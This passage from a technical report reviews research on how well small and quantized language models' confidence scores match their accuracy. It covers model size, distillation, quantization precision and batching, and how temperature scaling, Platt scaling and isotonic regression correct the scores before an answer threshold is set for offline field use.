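Another possible explanation is that the larger models' probes had fewer failures to learn from, because those models probably made fewer mistakes on the easy training questions. On a similar easy test, the error rates were 7.1%, 2.9% and 2.1% from the smallest model to the largest. Probes trained on deliberately impaired copies of the models showed no consistent trend with size.

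### A wider range of models and signals

When accuracy moves closer to a fixed confidence level, ECE can fall, but this can't improve how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones. AUROC measures that ranking, so any improvement in AUROC with model size must have another cause.

In *Calibration Is Not Enough*, Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) found some improvement of both kinds. They tested eleven models with known sizes, from 7 to 123 billion parameters, on four sets of open questions. For the size comparison, they used nine confidence signals, including answer probability, P(True), stated confidence and probes. Because some signals and datasets give better scores at any model size, they standardized scores for each signal and dataset within each model family before comparing sizes.

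ECE, Brier score and AUROC all tended to improve with size, though less than earlier papers had reported. Xia and colleagues think this is because earlier papers often looked at a single signal, such as answer probability or stated confidence, and averaging over many signals dilutes the trend. The comparison begins at 7 billion parameters, so it includes only the largest of the models that fit on a modest laptop. For smaller models, the evidence on ranking comes mainly from Shen's work, in which AUROC rose only from chance to a modest level.

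Stated confidence was also a poor guide in this larger group. Averaged over all eleven models, its ECE was 0.15 on SciQ, a set of science questions, and 0.61 on PopQA, which asks about many little-known people and things. Its AUROC was nearly the same on both, at 0.64 and 0.66. A link to a larger model would give a unit better answers, but the larger model's stated confidence might still be badly calibrated on hard questions.

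### Base models are calibrated at every size

Nakkiran and colleagues reached a different result by measuring a different kind of confidence. They used self-consistency, sampling 50 answers to each question and taking the agreement rate as the measure of confidence.

Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 evaluations on models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, using two sets of math problems and two sets of factual questions. Base models that answered directly, in a word or a sentence, were nearly always well calibrated, including those with 1 billion parameters or fewer. Calibration error did not correlate with accuracy, which they used as their main stand-in for scale.

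Their explanation is based on the training objective. Suppose a model gives one meaning a 70% probability in cases where that meaning is right only 60% of the time. Moving some of that probability to the alternatives would lower the model's error on the training text. Training that minimizes this error should already have made such a simple correction, whatever the model's size.

The correction is simple only if the model can predict the spread of its own answers before writing. To test this, the researchers gave Qwen2.5 base models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters a small add-on trained to predict that spread for school mathematics problems. The better the add-on could learn to predict it, the better calibrated the model was. When base models reasoned step by step, they couldn't predict the result in advance, and they became poorly calibrated on mathematics. On school mathematics they were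 underconfident, because the most common answer was almost always right but only slightly more common than the alternatives.

Models tuned to follow instructions were often overconfident. A model that puts all its probability on one answer has a calibration error equal to its error rate:

largest calibration error of an overconfident model = 1 − accuracy

An overconfident model's calibration error can reach 0.66 at 34% accuracy, but it can't exceed 0.12 at 88%. Apart from this limit, Nakkiran and colleagues saw little relation between accuracy and calibration error in the overconfident models. Their result is compatible with Shen's because a more accurate model has less room to be overconfident, even if its confidence is no more informative.

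A unit would have trouble using the good calibration of small base models. A base model doesn't follow instructions reliably, and drawing 50 samples per question would take far too long for most uses. The theory also applies only to questions like those in the training text. Nakkiran and colleagues expect it to fail on the misconceptions that TruthfulQA tests, and it might fail on military procedures that rarely appear in public text.

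Calibration wouldn't make up for missing knowledge. If a calibrated model gets 20% of questions right, its average confidence is also 20%. If it answers only when its confidence is at least 80%, it can answer at most a quarter of the questions, because a larger share would raise its average confidence above 20%.

### Long passages of text

Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, asked whether a model's uncertainty matches its error when it writes whole passages. They compared two averages, each taken per token:

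entropy calibration error = | average of −log p on the model's own text − average of −log p on human text |

Here p is the probability the model gives to each token. The measure doesn't use an answer key, so it can't show whether a statement is true. Base models of 0.4 to 72 billion parameters continued Wikipedia articles, stories and computer programs for up to 1,024 tokens. As the text got longer, the models' own writing became less predictable to them, while human writing did not.

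Larger models were only slightly better calibrated on prose. Calibration error changes roughly as N^b, where N is the number of parameters. For prose, b was about 0 in two older model families and −0.13 in two newer ones. For code, b was −0.2 and −0.35.

Cao and colleagues attribute the difference to rare words. In their simplified account, a model goes wrong when it produces a word it saw only once in training. If a word's frequency is proportional to 1/r^α, where r is its frequency rank, the chance of producing such a word after training on m words is proportional to m^(1/α − 1). For the stories, α is 1.114, so the predicted exponent is −0.10, and reducing the error tenfold would take ten billion times as much data. For code, α is 1.5 and the predicted exponent is −0.33.

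With an exponent of −0.10, replacing a 0.5-billion-parameter model with a 14-billion-parameter one would cut the error by about 28%. With the exponent of −0.35 measured for code in the newer families, the same change would cut it by about 69%.

These base models are too random, which is the opposite error from stating 95% confidence in a wrong dose. Instruction tuning makes them less random, and the largest models end up not random enough. The slow improvement is relevant to long reports drafted by a local model, but it doesn't contradict the large drop in ECE that Shen measured on short answers.

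### Image classifiers below 20 million parameters

Alnemari and colleagues trained 90 image classifiers, all far smaller than any language model discussed here, to sort small pictures into 100 classes. The classifiers have 22,000 to 19.8 million parameters, so the largest has about 4% as many as Qwen2.5-0.5B.

In a plain convolutional design, ECE followed an inverted U, rising from 0.013 in the smallest network to 0.110 at 1.2 million parameters, then falling to 0.082 at 4.7 million. In the other design, MobileNetV2, ECE rose throughout, from 0.016 to 0.072.

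ECE again follows the gap between confidence and accuracy, but here confidence changes more than accuracy. The plain network with 1.2 million parameters had an average confidence of 83% and an accuracy of 71.8%. From the second-largest MobileNetV2 to the largest, accuracy improved by only 0.14 points, while ECE rose from 0.059 to 0.072.

Training probably explains why size had the opposite effect on these classifiers from its effect on language models. Each classifier trained on the same 50,000 pictures 200 times, enough for the larger ones to fit those pictures almost perfectly while still misclassifying about a quarter of new ones. Nakkiran and colleagues point out that developers of language models monitor the error on new text and stop training before it rises, whereas developers of image classifiers often continue as long as accuracy doesn't fall.

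Alnemari and colleagues play down the good calibration of their smallest network, attributing it mainly to a match between its average confidence, 0.425, and its accuracy, 41.7%. But matching averages don't guarantee a low ECE, because overconfidence in one bin doesn't cancel underconfidence in another. The network's confidence averaged 0.57 on right answers and 0.32 on wrong ones, so its scores were spread over several bins, and an ECE of 0.013 means that confidence was close to accuracy in most of those bins. The network does seem well calibrated on this test, despite its low accuracy. The result comes from one image dataset and gives no reason to expect the same of a small language model.

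### Small models trained by larger ones

Many small models are trained partly by distillation, in which a small model, the student, learns to reproduce the written answers or token probabilities of a large one, the teacher. EdgeRunner 20B is a similar case because its training data was mostly written by models.

None of the studies discussed here compares a distilled model with an otherwise identical one trained without a teacher, so distillation's effect on calibration has to be inferred. Nakkiran and colleagues' argument implies that a student that learns by imitation should become calibrated to its training text. In distillation, that text consists of the teacher's answers, which aren't always true.

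Suppose the student gives 80% confidence to a group of answers, and the teacher would give the same answer in 80% of those cases. If the teacher is right 90% of the time, whether or not the student agrees with it, they agree and are both right in 72% of cases. The student can be right in at most another 2%, where they disagree and the teacher is wrong. Its 80% confidence would then be 6 to 8 points too high, even though it had learned the teacher's answers as intended.

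A student model's calibration also depends on the form of the teacher's output. If the teacher gives one dose a probability of 0.70 and another 0.30, a student trained on those probabilities can learn the teacher's uncertainty. If it is trained only on the teacher's most probable answer, the first dose will be the target every time, and the student will learn to be nearly certain of it.

Copied confidence figures would probably be worse. A teacher model that is right 90% of the time can correctly state 90% confidence, but a student that copies the figure and is right only 60% of the time would be overconfident by 30 points, much like the small models in Shen's tests. Cacioli avoided this problem when retraining Gemma 3 4B by basing each confidence target on the small model's own record of right and wrong answers.

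In the closest experiment, Nakkiran and colleagues tested three versions of Mistral-7B: the base model, one tuned on example replies, and one trained further on preferences between replies. The first two were better calibrated than the third, which was significantly miscalibrated. The two tuned versions come from the Zephyr project, whose developers call their method distillation. This suggests that imitating a teacher model can leave calibration largely intact and that preference training does more harm. But no version was tuned without a teacher, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of distillation.

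### Which forms of the claim hold

On the same questions, the confidence figures that smaller models write usually exceed their accuracy by more than those of larger models in the same family. Weaker evidence suggests that smaller models are also worse at giving correct answers higher confidence than incorrect ones. There is no good evidence that small size alone prevents good calibration, since base models with 1 billion parameters or fewer can be well calibrated when confidence is measured by agreement among their sampled answers.

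Even the trend in stated confidence disappears once a developer corrects the figures using labelled questions. After Shen corrected them with 200 questions from each benchmark, Qwen2.5-0.5B had an ECE of 0.022 on ARC, slightly better than the 0.033 of Qwen2.5-14B. But the smaller model still got only 34% of the questions right, and its stated confidence was little better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. Most of its corrected figures would have to be close to 34%, so a unit that required 80% confidence would get almost no answers from it.

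## How quantization changes confidence

Shen tested only quantized models, so low precision may have caused some of the poor calibration that appeared to come from small size. A unit can hardly avoid quantization, because an 8-billion-parameter model takes up 16 GB of memory at 16 bits per weight but only a little over 4 GB at 4 bits.

### How rounding reverses close calls

The simplest method, round-to-nearest, splits the weights into small groups and gives each group its own scale. Khan, L and Misri (2026), in *Bits or permutations?*, used groups of 64 and this formula, where b is the number of bits:

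scale = largest absolute weight in the group / (2^(b−1) − 1)

The software divides each weight by the scale, rounds the result to a whole number and stores that number. To use the weight, it multiplies the stored number by the scale. If the largest weight in a group is 0.70, the 4-bit scale is 0.70/7 = 0.10, so a weight of 0.34 becomes 0.30 and a weight of 0.04 becomes 0. With 3 bits, the scale is 0.70/3 ≈ 0.23, so the 0.34 becomes 0.23 and every weight smaller than about 0.12 becomes 0. In the smaller of Khan and colleagues' two models, rounding set 0.9% of the weights to zero at 8 bits, 16% at 4 bits and 35% at 3 bits.

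These errors pass through all the layers and shift the logits of the answer options. Suppose a full-precision model gives option A a logit of 2.10 and option B 2.00. If rounding lowers A by 0.15 relative to B, the model picks B instead. With logits of 5 and 1, the model still picks A after the same shift, and A's probability falls only from 0.982 to 0.979.

The reversal barely changes the confidence score. A had a probability of 0.525 before rounding, and B has 0.512 afterward. If the medic's laptop withholds answers below 0.80, the medic sees neither answer. Reversals between nearly tied answers do the most harm when the software always answers.

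*The Vulnerability Window* (2026) treats the effect of rounding as random noise added to the gap between the two options:

P(flip) = Φ(−|m| / σ)

Here m is the gap at full precision, σ is the typical size of the noise, and Φ gives the share of a bell curve below a value. With σ at 0.15, a gap of 0.10 reverses 25% of the time, a gap of 0.30 about 2% of the time, and a gap of 4 almost never. The paper tested this on reward models, which score the replies of other models. In all 30 combinations of model and quantization method, at least 88.9% of the reversals occurred where the gap was under 2σ.

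The formula can fail badly outside that setting. When Qwen2.5-3B was used as a judge and rounded to 4 bits, the formula predicted that 23.6% of its decisions would change, but 37.6% did. Many of the decisions that changed had gaps of three to five times the noise and should not have changed.

Quantization noise seems to have no preferred direction. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (Almeida Felicio, 2026) measured next-token choices in 802 compressed or otherwise altered copies of 19 models. When the top two tokens were nearly tied, the gap between them shrank about as often as it grew.

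### Changed answers behind steady accuracy

Compressing a model can change many of its answers with little effect on its accuracy. If 8 of 100 answers go from right to wrong and 7 go from wrong to right, accuracy falls by only one point, although 15 answers have changed. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) introduced the term "flips" for these changes. In most of its tests, accuracy changed by 2% or less, but 5% or more of the answers often flipped, and the share reached 13.6%. One method that stored weights at 8 bits and left activations at 16 bits caused almost no flips.

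Flips are mostly close calls, where the right answer is probably often one of the two leading options. That would help explain why losses and gains nearly cancel, even though a wrong answer to a four-option question has only a one-in-three chance of becoming right if it changes at random.

Because of flips, test results from before quantization don't fully carry over to the quantized model. If a developer tests a model on 200 dosage questions at full precision and ships a 4-bit version with the same accuracy, some of the doses it got right will now be wrong.

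Rounding has more chances to change free text, because the model selects every token in turn. If rounding alters 1% of token choices independently, a 100-token reply has a 63% chance of at least one change, and the text after that change may also differ. Many of these changes affect only the wording, but some could alter the digits of a dose.

### The 2024 study that raised the concern

Much of the concern about calibration comes from *When Quantization Affects Confidence of Large Language Models?* by Proskurina, Brun and colleagues (2024). They used 4-bit GPTQ to quantize 13 models ranging from 125 million to 13 billion parameters, then compared the models on six benchmarks of reading, science and common sense. GPTQ quantizes a model one layer at a time, using sample text to keep each layer's output close to the original.

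The table shows their results for models of about 7 billion parameters on HellaSwag, a benchmark in which a model picks the most plausible ending for a text.

| Model | Probability of the true answer, before → after | Confidence in the chosen answer, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOM | 46.24% → 45.23% | 96.26% → 96.30% |
| OPT | 50.37% → 49.78% | 96.51% → 96.50% |
| Mistral | 61.14% → 59.73% | 96.85% → 96.89% |
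| LLaMA | 56.83% → 53.69% | 96.80% → 96.48% |

All four drops in the probability of the true answer were statistically significant, but in the last column only LLaMA's change was significant. These models were extremely overconfident before quantization. Afterward, their answers were slightly worse, but their confidence was about the same.

Calibration error is a more direct test of calibration than the probability a model gives the true answer, which should fall if the model becomes less accurate. Proskurina and colleagues report that quantization generally increases calibration error, most clearly for LLaMA on HellaSwag, where it rose 4 percentage points from 37.8. But on the yes-or-no questions of BoolQ, it fell by 2.9 points for the smallest BLOOM model and 3.5 for the smallest OPT model. They tested the significance of changes in confidence and entropy but not in calibration error, so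 some of the smaller changes may be noise.

They also found that confidence shifted most on questions where the full-precision model was already unsure. This follows largely from how logits become probabilities. A logit shift of 0.15 moves a probability of 0.50 by nearly 4 percentage points, but one of 0.982 by only about 0.3. Rounding could therefore disturb the logits equally on every question and still produce this pattern. This is fairly reassuring for a unit, because the scores that move most belong mainly to answers that a high threshold would withhold anyway.

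### Later tests of calibration and ranking

In *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs*, Singh and Sajjad (2025) reached a milder conclusion with newer models. They tested five models of about 3 to 7 billion parameters on five datasets at 16, 8 and 4 bits. Confidence usually fell slightly at 4 bits, and calibration error did not change in a consistent direction. Calibration tended to improve for Mistral-7B and to stay level or get worse for two Qwen models. Llama-2-7B was better calibrated at 8 bits and erratic at 4, while Phi-2 was stable at 4 bits and erratic at 8.

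A few combinations changed much more. At 4 bits, Llama-2-7B's confidence fell by 13% and its accuracy by 14% on a test of toxic comments. When both fall together, calibration can stay about the same while the model gets worse. Fewer bits did not always give worse results. Phi-2 lost 17% of its accuracy on film reviews at 8 bits.

Neither study tested whether quantization changes the subjects on which a model's confidence is most informative. A developer might find that the full-precision model's confidence score works well for medical questions and poorly for mechanical ones, and set rules for the unit accordingly. Cacioli (2026), in *Quantisation Reshapes the Metacognitive Geometry of Language Models*, compared Llama-3-8B at 16 bits and in a 5-bit format on the same 3,000 trivia questions, using the average log-probability of the answer's tokens as the confidence signal.

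Cacioli ranked four subjects by AUROC and by M-ratio. The M-ratio is meant to show how well a model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, given the model's level of ability. It divides a measure of that separation by a measure of the model's performance on the questions.

| Subject | AUROC, 16-bit | AUROC, 5-bit | M-ratio, 16-bit | M-ratio, 5-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arts | 0.680 | 0.710 | 1.542 | 0.606 |
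| History | 0.672 | 0.669 | 0.470 | 0.615 |
| Geography | 0.668 | 0.629 | 0.798 | 1.210 |
| Science | 0.643 | 0.619 | 1.436 | 1.352 |

The subjects kept the same order when ranked by AUROC, but arts fell from first to last when ranked by M-ratio. Cacioli reports a rank correlation of 0.00 between the two sets of M-ratios, but the published values give −0.20. With only four subjects, neither figure is very informative. Cacioli attributes the change in M-ratio ranking to the ratio's divisor, which changed by different amounts in different subjects, and warns that the ratio is unstable when the divisor is small, as it was here for science.

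The stable AUROC order is also weak evidence. Four subjects would keep the same order by chance one time in 24, and their AUROCs at 16 bits differ by less than 0.04. The model sampled tokens at a temperature of 1.0, so two runs at the same precision would have differed somewhat. Still, AUROC changed by no more than 0.04 in any subject and rose in one, so the 5-bit format did not seriously degrade this signal.

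### An audit of eight models below 2 billion parameters

The studies so far attribute any change in a score to quantization. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models*, asked how much of the change comes from the way researchers measure it:

measured change = true change + change in measurement error

A test error that is the same at both precisions can hide part of a real effect but can't create one. If quantization changes the error, the test results can show an effect that doesn't exist or make a real one appear reversed.

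The researchers tested eight models with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters, both at 16 bits and with two quantization methods from a popular software library. LLM.int8() uses 8 bits, and NF4 uses 4 bits, with levels spaced to suit the usual distribution of weights. Comparing each quantized model with its 16-bit version on five benchmarks gave 80 changes in expected calibration error (ECE).

In 11 of the 80, the 95% interval excluded zero. About 4 would do so by chance alone. Calibration improved in 6 of the 11 and got worse in 5. Splitting the 11 by precision shows where the excess lies:

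| Method | Changes tested | Intervals excluding zero | Expected by chance | Improvements | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit LLM.int8() | 40 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 4-bit NF4 | 40 | 8 | 2 | 4 | 4 |

At 8 bits, the count is close to chance, and calibration worsened in only one case, where expected calibration error (ECE) rose by 0.009. At 4 bits, quantization appears to change calibration, but it improved it as often as it worsened it.

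An interval that includes zero can also include sizable changes, so Abbas and colleagues tested for equivalence as well. They showed that 48 of the 80 changes were smaller than 0.02 and 68 were smaller than 0.03. For the other 12, the data didn't rule out a change of 0.03 or more.

Calibration worsened most for SmolLM2-135M on BoolQ at 4 bits, where ECE rose by 0.154. Even at full precision, this model barely distinguished "Yes" questions from "No" questions, with an AUROC of 0.517. Quantization reduced its share of "Yes" answers from 58% to 19%, while the true share was 62%.

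That shift alone would produce much of the damage. A model that answers at random but says "Yes" 58% of the time would be right on about 52% of these questions:

0.58 × 0.62 + 0.42 × 0.38 = 0.52

If the model says "Yes" 19% of the time, it is right on about 43% of questions. The predicted loss in accuracy is 9 points, and the measured loss was 10.7. The model knew few of the answers to begin with, but after quantization it favored "No", the less common answer.

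Abbas and colleagues checked this by recentring. They added one constant to the model's "Yes" score on every question, and chose the constant using the other half of the questions. This moves all the answers toward "Yes" or "No" together without changing their order. After recentring, the ECE increase of 0.154 became a decrease of 0.031. The second-largest increase, 0.037 for Llama-3.2-1B on the same benchmark, became a decrease of 0.008. Recentring also removed most of two improvements on BoolQ, so shifts toward one answer had also made some quantized models look better calibrated.

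Recentring identifies the cause but doesn't help someone using the uncorrected model. A soldier who asks SmolLM2-135M whether a procedure is safe will get "No" too often. A developer can correct much of this error with a single constant estimated from labelled questions. This works only for yes-or-no answers, and the constant has to be estimated on the quantized version.

In the audit, the measured effect of quantization also depended heavily on the scoring method. Abbas and colleagues had SmolLM2-1.7B choose between a correct and an invented answer on 2,000 questions. When they scored each answer separately by average log-probability per token, 4-bit quantization appeared to raise accuracy by 9.8 points. With total log-probability, the gain was 0.8 points. When the prompt listed both answers under letters, accuracy appeared to fall by 13.6 points, or by 7.3 when they averaged over both orders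 of the options.

Part of the disagreement comes from the position of the answer options. NF4 quantization changed how often all eight models picked the first option, raising the rate in five and lowering it in three, by up to 11 points. A supplier could truthfully report that quantization helped or hurt the same model, depending on the test.

Quantization changed some answers even where it had no apparent overall effect. On TruthfulQA, no model's accuracy changed by more than 1.3 percentage points at 4 bits, but 2.9% to 8.1% of the questions went from right to wrong or the reverse.

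### Answers that depend on the rest of the batch

Software that handles many prompts often runs them together in a batch and pads the shorter ones to match the longest. With LLM.int8(), the answer to one prompt can change depending on the other prompts in its batch.

Abbas and colleagues scored 500 questions with six models, batching the questions in four ways, including one at a time. Changing the batching changed 0.8% to 6.4% of the 8-bit answers, compared with at most 0.6% at 16 bits. In two of the models, it changed more answers than quantization did. Padding questions scored one at a time changed 2.2% to 5.6% of the answers in the three models tested this way.

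The cause lies in the activations, which LLM.int8() also rounds to 8 bits. A computer adds numbers in a slightly different order when the batch shape changes, which slightly changes the rounding error. At 16 bits, the difference usually stays tiny. But if an activation is 41.499 in one batch and 41.501 in another, 8-bit rounding makes it 41 in the first and 42 in the second, so later layers receive clearly different inputs.

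The method also chooses a few unusually large activations from the whole batch to keep at 16 bits, and this step could have caused the dependence on the batch instead. The dependence remained in five of six models when Abbas and colleagues switched that step off, but disappeared when they kept all activations at 16 bits. With NF4, which rounds only the weights, rearranging the batch changed at most 0.4% of answers.

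Repeating exactly the same batch changed nothing, so a developer who runs a test twice and gets identical results could wrongly conclude that the answers would also stay the same in a different batch. A server may process the test questions in batches of 16, while the laptop later processes them one at a time. Overall accuracy may well match, but some individual answers will differ. An investigator who replays a single question to find out why the model gave a wrong dose may get a different dose.

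Longer replies vary more. When SmolLM2-1.7B wrote answers to 520 prompts in two batch orders, 92% were word-for-word identical at 16 bits, compared with 4% at 8 bits. This also affects checks that sample several answers in parallel, because some of the disagreement between the answers could come from the batch. Abbas and colleagues recommend testing with a batch size of one, which matches a laptop with a single user. The padding used in tests should also match the laptop's.

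Not all 4-bit methods are as steady as NF4. *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison* (2026) tested two models in NVFP4, another 4-bit format. Just restarting the same server software changed up to 20 decisions in one model and 22 in the other, about a seventh as many as changed between the 4-bit and full-precision versions. One model became less repeatable as precision fell, but the other didn't follow that pattern. Repeatability therefore has to be measured for each quantized version.

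### What holds at each bit width

Khan and colleagues tested the widest range of precisions. They ran Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-1.7B on 1,200 multiple-choice questions, each with its options in eight different orders, and measured confidence from the logits of the answer letters.

| Model | Bits | Accuracy | Average confidence | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 16 | 49.4% | 67.6% | 0.182 | 0.687 |
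| Qwen3-0.6B | 8 | 48.7% | 67.0% | 0.183 | 0.683 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 6 | 51.2% | 67.9% | 0.167 | 0.686 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 4 | 35.1% | 68.3% | 0.332 | 0.560 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 3 | 25.4% | 76.7% | 0.514 | 0.499 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 16 | 67.4% | 91.4% | 0.240 | 0.777 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 8 | 67.0% | 91.0% | 0.240 | 0.778 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 6 | 68.3% | 92.6% | 0.242 | 0.782 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 4 | 61.8% | 90.2% | 0.284 | 0.750 |
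| Qwen3-1.7B | 3 | 26.6% | 61.7% | 0.351 | 0.495 |

Simple rounding to 8 or 6 bits barely changed calibration or ranking. This result and the audit's 8-bit results give little support to the claim that quantization harms calibration at these precisions. Repeatability is a bigger problem with LLM.int8(). The threshold may also need resetting, since Salem and colleagues found that quantization affected coverage more than the error rate.

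At 4 bits, the effect of quantization on calibration depends on the method and the model. GPTQ mostly increased calibration error slightly, while NF4 improved calibration as often as it worsened it. Simple rounding clearly harmed calibration, especially in the smaller model. That model's confidence stayed near 68% while its accuracy fell by 14 points, so its expected calibration error rose by 0.15. Stated confidence similarly stayed level across model sizes while accuracy changed.

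Relabelling the scores could repair the ECE but not the drop in AUROC from 0.687 to 0.560. The 4-bit version of Qwen3-0.6B had come to rely on the position of the options, choosing A 78% of the time regardless of its content. Khan and colleagues countered this by asking each question four times, with every option in each position once, and averaging the probabilities. ECE fell from 0.332 to 0.087, AUROC rose to 0.658 and accuracy rose from 35% to 48%. The method requires four runs of the model instead of one, and it can't be used for a question about a dose, which has no options to reorder.

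The damage also affected confident answers. Khan and colleagues selected the questions where the full-precision 0.6B model had its widest margins. Reordering the options almost never changed that model's answers to these questions. At 4 bits, the model gave different answers under two different orders about half the time. A wide margin at full precision therefore offers little protection when rounding does this much damage, though close calls may still flip first.

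At 3 bits, simple rounding reduced both models to chance, with accuracy near 25% and AUROC near 0.5. Averaging four orders lowered the 3-bit 0.6B model's ECE to 0.054, below the full-precision model's single-run figure, but the 3-bit model still answered only 26% of the questions correctly.

These 3-bit results don't show how better quantization methods affect confidence. In *When Calibration Data Matter in Sub-4-Bit Language Model Quantization*, Jiang, Chen and Tian (2026) tested six models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. GPTQ and a similar method, AWQ, still gave working models at 3 bits, and two slower methods did so at 2 bits. At 70 billion parameters, GPTQ also worked at 2 bits. The study measured accuracy, not confidence; the "calibration data" in its title is the sample text that a quantization method uses to adjust its rounding. Proskurina and colleagues left 2- and 3-bit weights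 to future work in 2024, and none of the studies here reports ECE or AUROC for a 2- or 3-bit model that still answers well above chance.

In Almeida Felicio's tests, quantizing to 2 bits changed 94% to 100% of next-token choices. The more careful methods presumably change fewer, but developers should be especially cautious at 2 bits. They should treat the model as new and not assume that its confidence scores still mean what they did when tested at 16 bits.

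The evidence on laptops has two gaps at any precision. The audit left out GGUF, the file format many programs use to run models locally, and the only test here that covers it is Cacioli's, on one 5-bit model. All the studies also measured confidence from token probabilities, not from figures the model writes, so they can't show how much of the overconfidence in Shen's laptop tests came from quantization.

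## From a raw score to a threshold for answering

Once a developer has chosen a model, a precision and a confidence signal, the laptop can give every answer a score, but answers that score 0.93 may be right only half the time. The developer can correct the scores using labelled questions. The unit then has to choose the lowest score at which the software may show an answer, based on how much harm a wrong answer and a missing answer would each do.

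### Three standard corrections

A correction takes the raw score c and returns a new score ĉ without changing the model's answers. Temperature scaling and Platt scaling both work with the log-odds of the score:

L(c) = ln(c / (1 − c))

The log-odds are 0 at a confidence of 50%, positive above it and negative below it. The function σ, used earlier for the probe, turns log-odds back into a probability. A stated confidence of 100% has infinite log-odds, so the software has to cap it at, for example, 99%.

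Temperature scaling divides the log-odds by a single positive number, T:

ĉ = σ(L(c) / T)

A T above 1 pulls every score toward 50%. With T = 3, a stated confidence of 95% becomes 73%, because its log-odds fall from 2.94 to 0.98. This T is unrelated to the sampling temperature. When the signal is the probability of an answer option, the software divides all the options' logits by T before computing the probabilities. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, presented temperature scaling as a one-parameter version of Platt scaling and found it surprisingly effective on most of their image and document datasets.

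Platt scaling adds a constant:

ĉ = σ(a × L(c) + b)

The constant b moves all the scores up or down together, and a stretches or compresses them. If b is 0 and a is 1/T, the result is temperature scaling.

Isotonic regression fits a staircase instead of a smooth curve. It chooses the function f that minimizes

Σᵢ (f(cᵢ) − yᵢ)², where f never decreases as c rises

Here yᵢ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose a model gives 40 answers a confidence of 80% and gets 50% of them right, gives 60 answers 90% and gets 70% right, and gives 100 answers 95% and gets 60% right. Isotonic regression can't map a higher confidence to a lower value, so it merges the 90% and 95% groups and gives all 160 answers their combined accuracy of 64%.

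Shen fitted all three corrections to stated confidence, using 200 labelled questions from each benchmark. The table shows the effect on ECE for five of the 22 combinations of model and benchmark.

| Model and benchmark | Accuracy | Raw ECE | Temperature | Platt | Isotonic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, TruthfulQA | 22.4% | 0.631 | 0.283 | 0.060 | 0.050 |
| Gemma3-1B, ARC | 25.5% | 0.687 | 0.262 | 0.030 | 0.028 |
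| Llama3.1-8B, TruthfulQA | 50.7% | 0.401 | 0.055 | 0.067 | 0.067 |
| Gemma3-12B, TruthfulQA | 67.1% | 0.262 | 0.066 | 0.085 | 0.028 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, ARC | 91.8% | 0.023 | 0.033 | 0.033 | 0.028 |

Platt scaling gave a lower ECE than temperature scaling in 15 of the 22 combinations, sometimes by more than 0.20. Temperature scaling did better in six, never by more than 0.02. Shen writes that Platt scaling and isotonic regression improved calibration in every case, but the last row is an exception. That model's raw scores were already close to its accuracy, and fitting a curve to 200 questions introduces some error.

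A developer can't reuse a temperature (T) fitted to another model or subject. The best T for Qwen2.5-7B was 0.97 on ARC and 8.94 on TruthfulQA. In the 14 model-benchmark combinations where temperature scaling worked at all, Shen measured an average ECE of 0.157 with one T for everything, 0.155 with one T per benchmark, and 0.072 with a separate T for each model on each benchmark.

### Why a correction leaves the ranking alone

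A lower ECE does not help the software pick out wrong answers. Shen proves this for any strictly increasing correction, meaning one that always gives a higher raw score a higher corrected score.

1. If one answer has a higher raw score than another, it also has a higher corrected score, and answers that tie before the correction tie after it. The order is unchanged.
2. A threshold splits the ordered answers into an upper group, which the software shows, and a lower group, which it withholds. Since the order is the same, thresholds on the corrected scores produce exactly the same groups as thresholds on the raw scores.
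3. Coverage depends only on how many answers are in the upper group, and selective risk only on how many of those are wrong. Every combination of coverage and risk available after the correction was therefore available before it.
4. AUROC compares answers only by their order, so it stays the same too.

Suppose a model gives 50 answers a confidence of 95% and gets 35 of them right, and gives another 50 a confidence of 85% and gets 25 right. The ECE is 0.30. Changing the two confidence values to 70% and 50% reduces it to 0. Both before and after this correction, the unit can show either the 50 higher-confidence answers, with a 30% error rate, or all 100, with a 40% error rate, so no threshold can bring the error rate down to 20%.

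*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) shows in a matching lemma that when software picks the best of several replies, an increasing correction to the scores doesn't change which one it picks unless scores tie.

Isotonic regression can leave fewer thresholds to choose from, because raw scores on the same step of its staircase get the same confidence. In Shen's tests it reduced about 20 distinct confidence levels to 5 on average, and to one in the worst cases. With one level, the software can only answer everything or nothing, as with Model A. Platt scaling kept every level, because the fitted a was positive in all 22 combinations.

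Temperature scaling of option logits is a partial exception to the proof. Suppose a model gives one question's top option 0.64 and the other three options 0.12 each. On another question, it gives the top option 0.60, one rival 0.40 and the rest almost nothing. With T = 2, the top probabilities become about 0.43 and 0.55, so the second question now ranks above the first. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, explain that such reordering can improve selective prediction slightly. When they applied temperature scaling to image classifiers, ECE improved consistently, but the shortfall from a perfect ranking hardly changed. Averaging five separately trained networks reduced that shortfall the most, because averaging can reorder the answers substantially.

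Extra information about the question, such as its subject, can also change the ranking of answers. Suppose a model states 90% confidence both for medical answers, which are right 85% of the time, and for repair answers, which are right 55% of the time. A single calibration curve gives both the same corrected score, but separate curves for each subject would rank the medical answers higher. The software would need to recognize the subject, and the developer would need labelled questions for each.

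### Where temperature scaling cannot work

Qwen2.5-0.5B got 22.4% of the TruthfulQA questions right while usually stating a confidence of 80% or more. No value of T can correct this overconfidence. Shen's proof assumes that every stated confidence is above 50% and that accuracy is below 50%.

1. A confidence above 50% has positive log-odds.
2. Dividing a positive number by T, which is also positive, gives a positive number, however large T is.
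3. Positive log-odds always convert to a probability above 50%, so every corrected score is above 50%, and so is their average.
4. ECE is at least as large as the gap between average confidence and accuracy, because gaps in different bins can't cancel.

For this model,

ECE > 0.50 − 0.224 = 0.276

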